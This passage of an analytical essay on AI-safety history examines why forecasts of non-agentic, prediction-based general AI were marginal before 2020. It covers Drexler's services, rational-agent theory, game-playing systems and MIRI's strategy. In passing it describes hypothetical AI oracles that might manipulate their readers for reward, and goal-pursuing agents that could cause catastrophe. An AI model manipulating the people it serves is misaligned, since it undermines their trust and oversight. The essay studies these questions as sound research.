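Hindsight also affects which forecasts people look up. In 2022, janus knew of only one early discussion of what would happen if text prediction kept improving, a short 2019 post by a LessWrong user called Gurkenglas. It described GPT-2 as a possible source of superintelligence that "sure doesn't look like AI services". A commenter pointed out that Byrnes had also written about the idea in 2019. There may be other posts like these, and there are certainly many wrong guesses that nobody rereads. If 200 people each made a different guess with a 3 percent chance of being right, about six would later look farsighted.

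Scoring a whole debate, such as the one between Yudkowsky and Hanson, reduces this problem because they chose their subjects before anyone knew the outcomes. The scorer still has to decide which passages count as predictions.

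## Why these views were marginal before 2020

Few people planned around these forecasts before 2020, but some were much more marginal than others. Christiano had colleagues and funding, Drexler worked at a respected institute, and Byrnes posted online in his spare time.

### How marginal, and among whom

A yearly review of AI safety research, written to help donors choose charities, described about 90 works from 2019. Only two of them, Drexler's report and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", made a forecast of the kind this report covers. A few others developed Christiano's ideas about supervising AI. The review left out Byrnes's posts and covered GPT-2 mainly through the dispute over whether OpenAI should have released it. The count is rough because the 90 works also included papers on asteroids and moral philosophy.

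Judged by budgets, Christiano's view had less support than MIRI's but was hardly obscure. MIRI spent about $6 million in 2019. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Shah was a student, spent $2 million, and Ought, a small San Francisco group that tested Christiano's idea of splitting hard questions into easier ones, spent $1 million. Christiano was at OpenAI, which paid for its own safety research.

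When people in AI safety said "AGI", they usually meant an agent, Cottier and Shah noted in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019). Their paper maps 15 disputed hypotheses, seven of which concern whether general AI would be an agent, whether it would be one system, or whether existing methods would scale to it. They chose ideas that had received relatively little examination, so the map can't show how many people held each view. None of the 15 hypotheses was about AI that learns only by prediction.

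Drexler was well placed to get a hearing because Bostrom's own institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, published his report. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, reviewed the report in *Book Review* (August 2019). He recalled Drexler telling him a few years earlier that the work was getting a "mixed reception". Alexander sent his review to several people, who said they still thought superintelligent agents were more likely than superintelligent services. Many cited Gwern's essay and Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky. Alexander did not reach a conclusion himself.

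AI services also appeared in three overviews of the field. Shah's talk *AGI Safety Research Agendas* (2019) listed them beside "embedded agency", MIRI's work on agents that are part of the world they reason about. They were one of nine topics in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, and the opening summary of Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) mentioned them. However, all three overviews came from Shah, so they are better evidence of his own interest than of the field's.

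LeCun's view of prediction was prominent among machine-learning researchers. He presented his cake comparison in a 2016 keynote at one of the field's main conferences. Anyone in AI safety could have heard it, but it was 2019 before Byrnes worked out at length what it might mean for safety.

### A theory made for agents

Much of the existing theory described rational agents, so researchers who wanted to prove something about advanced AI had a reason to assume it would be one. In *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, Carroll (2018) found that most approaches assumed an AI that maximizes expected utility. He argued that all of these could be recast as versions of one scheme in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at first.

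The assumption affected even research on AI that only answers questions. For example, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke designed an oracle that could not gain anything by manipulating its readers. Sometimes software checks the oracle's answer, rewards the oracle if the answer is right, and deletes the answer before anyone sees it. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. This solves a problem that arises only if the oracle wants rewards. Byrnes's predictor, which stops learning before anyone uses it, would not obviously have this problem.

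Rational choice theory only partly explains why these views were marginal, because some of the dissenters knew it very well. Shah had accepted the argument from rational choice before he found the gap in it. Even after finding it, he wrote in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* that the intuitions and conceptual arguments for expecting goal-directed AI were "still quite strong". Researchers had also chosen the theory partly because they already expected AI to be an agent. The theory probably helped sustain that expectation, but it is less likely to have created it.

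### The influence of games

The most famous AI systems of the 2010s were game-playing agents. In 2015 DeepMind reported that one reinforcement learning algorithm had learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. Victories by AlphaGo, AlphaZero and OpenAI Five followed between 2015 and 2019. Each system chose actions over many steps in order to win, and writers on AI risk had said a dangerous AI would pursue its goals in the same way.

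These successes influenced how researchers described the safety problem. A DeepMind research plan, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), addressed how to create "agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions". It used AlphaGo's Move 37, which no human would have recommended but which turned the game in AlphaGo's favor, as an example of the creativity people want from AI. Its example of unwanted behavior was an agent that scores well by exploiting a bug in a simulator. Both examples involve a system that searches for ways to succeed.

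Ngo reported in *Comments on CAIS* that many machine-learning researchers expected superhuman AGI to come from training reinforcement learners in simulated worlds. He added that such agents would not stay within a bounded task just because someone used them as services. Alexander similarly worried that an AI might develop human-like drives if the easiest way to give it common sense was to let it train itself in a simulated world, as AlphaGo had trained itself at Go. He thought this process would resemble evolution.

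A comment under *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* shows how firmly some people expected AI companies to focus on deep reinforcement learning. The commenter suggested trying to persuade DeepMind and OpenAI to move resources from it to supervised learning that needs fewer examples. This would be worth doing only if the companies were otherwise going to pursue reinforcement learning. Shah published the review four months before OpenAI announced GPT-3.

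But the unified-agent picture is older than these successes, so Atari and Go could only strengthen an expectation that already existed.

The games were also weaker evidence for a general agent than they seemed. DeepMind used the same algorithm for all 49 Atari games but trained a separate network for each one, and it trained AlphaZero separately for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. A general learning method thus produced systems that could each play only one game. Someone who looked only at the finished systems could reasonably have sided with Drexler. Alexander pointed out that Google Translate and AlphaGo were two different AIs, and saw no reason to write a single AI that did both jobs.

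Many of the AI systems people used every day, such as those for translation, speech recognition and sorting photographs, were not agents. They had mostly learned from examples rather than by acting in an environment. They got less attention in debates about general AI than game-playing agents did, perhaps because beating a champion is more dramatic than improving a translation.

### Reasoning from the human case

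Ngo's first reason for expecting general AI to be an agent was that humans, the only example of general intelligence, are individuals who pursue open-ended goals. He thought this reason was stronger if AI progress came mainly from a partly random search using a lot of computing power, like evolution, and weaker if engineers designed AI on clear principles.

While explaining Drexler's position, Alexander argued that engineers could build separate AI systems for writing, invention and strategy, without the drives that accompany these abilities in humans. He compared this to how evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers built a car, a crane and a gun.

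Language models matched neither analogy. GPT-3 did many kinds of work with a single network, much as a person does with a single brain, but it did not pursue goals of its own. The human example was therefore useful for predicting that general ability would come in one system, but for several years it was misleading about whether that system would have goals.

It is hard to tell how much this reasoning influenced anyone besides Ngo. The human example can also support different conclusions. LeCun too started from how people learn, and it led him to put prediction ahead of rewards.

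### Researchers who thought it was too early

Many machine-learning researchers considered general AI too distant to be worth discussing in detail. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading conferences. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers of 352 researchers gave a 50 percent chance within 45 years. But answers to a question about automating every occupation gave a 50 percent chance within about 120 years.

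A machine that can do every task can also do every job, so these dates should be fairly close together. The gap suggests that many respondents had not thought much about the subject. However, they also gave a 10 percent chance of machines doing every task within nine years, so they were far from dismissing the idea. The question was about what machines would be able to do, so the answers do not show whether researchers expected agents.

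In 2012, Yudkowsky responded to Karnofsky's complaint that MIRI never discussed tool AI by saying that hardly anybody else had thought of it as the obvious solution either. His examples of people who hadn't were John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, and Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind. The leading AI textbook had three and a half pages on AI risk that didn't mention tool AI. Other people favored different solutions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted humans to merge with AI, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted AI that valued a certain kind of complexity.

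This is a fair defense of MIRI against the charge of negligence, since no small charity could answer every proposal, but it is weak evidence about whether general AI would be an agent. Researchers who had spent little time on the dangers of general AI were unlikely to have compared safer forms of it, so their failure to propose an idea does not mean they had considered and rejected it.

People in AI safety neglected these views even though they took general AI seriously, so the attitude of outside researchers can't explain the neglect either. That attitude may explain why so few outsiders challenged the assumptions of people in AI safety. When LeCun debated the subject in public with Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in October 2019, the skeptics generally agreed that safety work was important but expected engineers to do it anyway as they built the systems.

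### Blog posts and a 200-page report

The forecasts were not easy to find or read. Christiano, Gwern, Shah and Byrnes published theirs online as essays and posts, while Amodei's memo and Drexler's early drafts circulated privately. Alexander found Drexler's report less readable than Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and complained that its claims "start sounding the same after a while". Even Ngo, who had discussed the ideas with Drexler several times, had read most of the report but not all of it.

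The forecasts also contained few numbers. Byrnes, for example, stated no probability that readers could revise in light of GPT-2.

But the majority view had the same disadvantages. Yudkowsky had gained many of his readers through blog posts, and Omohundro and Bostrom did not assign probabilities to their main arguments. In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private, but it still increased its spending by more than half the next year.

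Alexander's experience also suggests that access was not the main problem. By the end of the report, he found its ideas "kind of common sense", which worried him because none of them had occurred to him when he read *Superintelligence* in 2014. His readers pointed out that Hanson had written about many AIs developing together and that others had discussed tool AI. Together, these ideas came close to Drexler's thesis. Alexander had read some of those discussions and thought he had failed to understand them, possibly because he had seen fewer real AI systems then.

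### Studying the most dangerous case

Safety researchers also had a reason to study agents even if agents were not the most likely outcome. Ngo argued that even if AI services came first, unified agents would be more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that it is easier to reduce a large risk than a small one. For example, he wrote that cutting a 50 percent risk by a tenth, which removes 5 percentage points, does more good than cutting a 5 percent risk by nine tenths, which removes 4.5.

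The calculation assumes that both kinds of system will exist. If there were only a 10 percent chance that anybody would build a unified agent, the work on agents would remove half a percentage point on average, and the work on services would be far more valuable. Ngo thought people would build such agents eventually, because countries are bad at coordinating to prevent it. His argument about priorities therefore depended on a forecast, and he was less confident in it than in his other claims.

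MIRI had a different reason, which its staff explained to Karnofsky, Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt in 2013. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". MIRI did not work on making such a system safe because it thought safety had to be designed in from the start, as it is in autopilot software. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of making an AI safe by handing some results to a project that was about to destroy the world.

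Steinhardt was less convinced. He thought that the more technical safety work people did in advance, the later they could add safety to a system. Amodei asked why a larger AI should be dangerous just because it contained an image-recognition network whose inner workings nobody understood. Yudkowsky answered that he would be comfortable using most statistical learning methods of the time as parts of a safe AI, but was much more worried about what the same algorithms would do on a computer the size of the moon.

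MIRI's leaders took the machine-learning route seriously years before Christiano's essay, though they did not predict that chatbots would be part of it. They ignored it in their research because they doubted that anyone could make the result safe. This was an odd use of worst-case reasoning, because if the fastest route to AGI was also the hardest to make safe, it was the worst case, and there was a strong argument for working on it. MIRI did begin a research program on advanced machine learning in 2016, though it assumed that alignment would need deep new insights. Its researchers mostly gave the program up because they found the problems intractable.

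### Which neglect was reasonable

Expecting the first general AI to be a reinforcement learner was reasonable until at least 2019. Before GPT-2, no text predictor had shown much ability at several unrelated tasks, and GPT-2's results were uneven. Byrnes published his posts a few months later, and GPT-3 appeared the following spring. Researchers had little time in between to reorganize their work around the idea, so it is understandable that some paid no attention to it.

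Drexler's critics read his report and answered it, and they turned out to be largely right about whether there would be one system or many. It was also sensible for some researchers to concentrate on agents because agents seemed more dangerous, as long as they remembered that this was a choice about priorities.

Ignoring the possibility that existing methods would scale is harder to excuse. Christiano claimed only that its probability was above 10 percent, so a skeptic had to be about 90 percent sure that existing methods would not scale. Marcus's evidence about the networks of 2018 did not justify that much confidence about larger ones. This neglect was also far from universal, since OpenAI and DeepMind both had safety teams working with existing methods by 2018.

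The least reasonable habit was treating "general AI" and "agent" as nearly the same thing. Karnofsky objected to this in 2012, but in 2019 Cottier and Shah reported that people still usually meant an agent when they talked about general AI. Researchers could have noticed the problem without larger computers or new experiments. Shah's twitching robot, for example, was a thought experiment based on a theorem from the 1940s. Yudkowsky argued strongly that a powerful tool would be hard to make safe, but his arguments did not establish that the first general systems would have goals of their own. Researchers could have kept studying agents while a few of them asked what people should do if general systems without goals arrived first, and how long it would take someone to turn those systems into agents.
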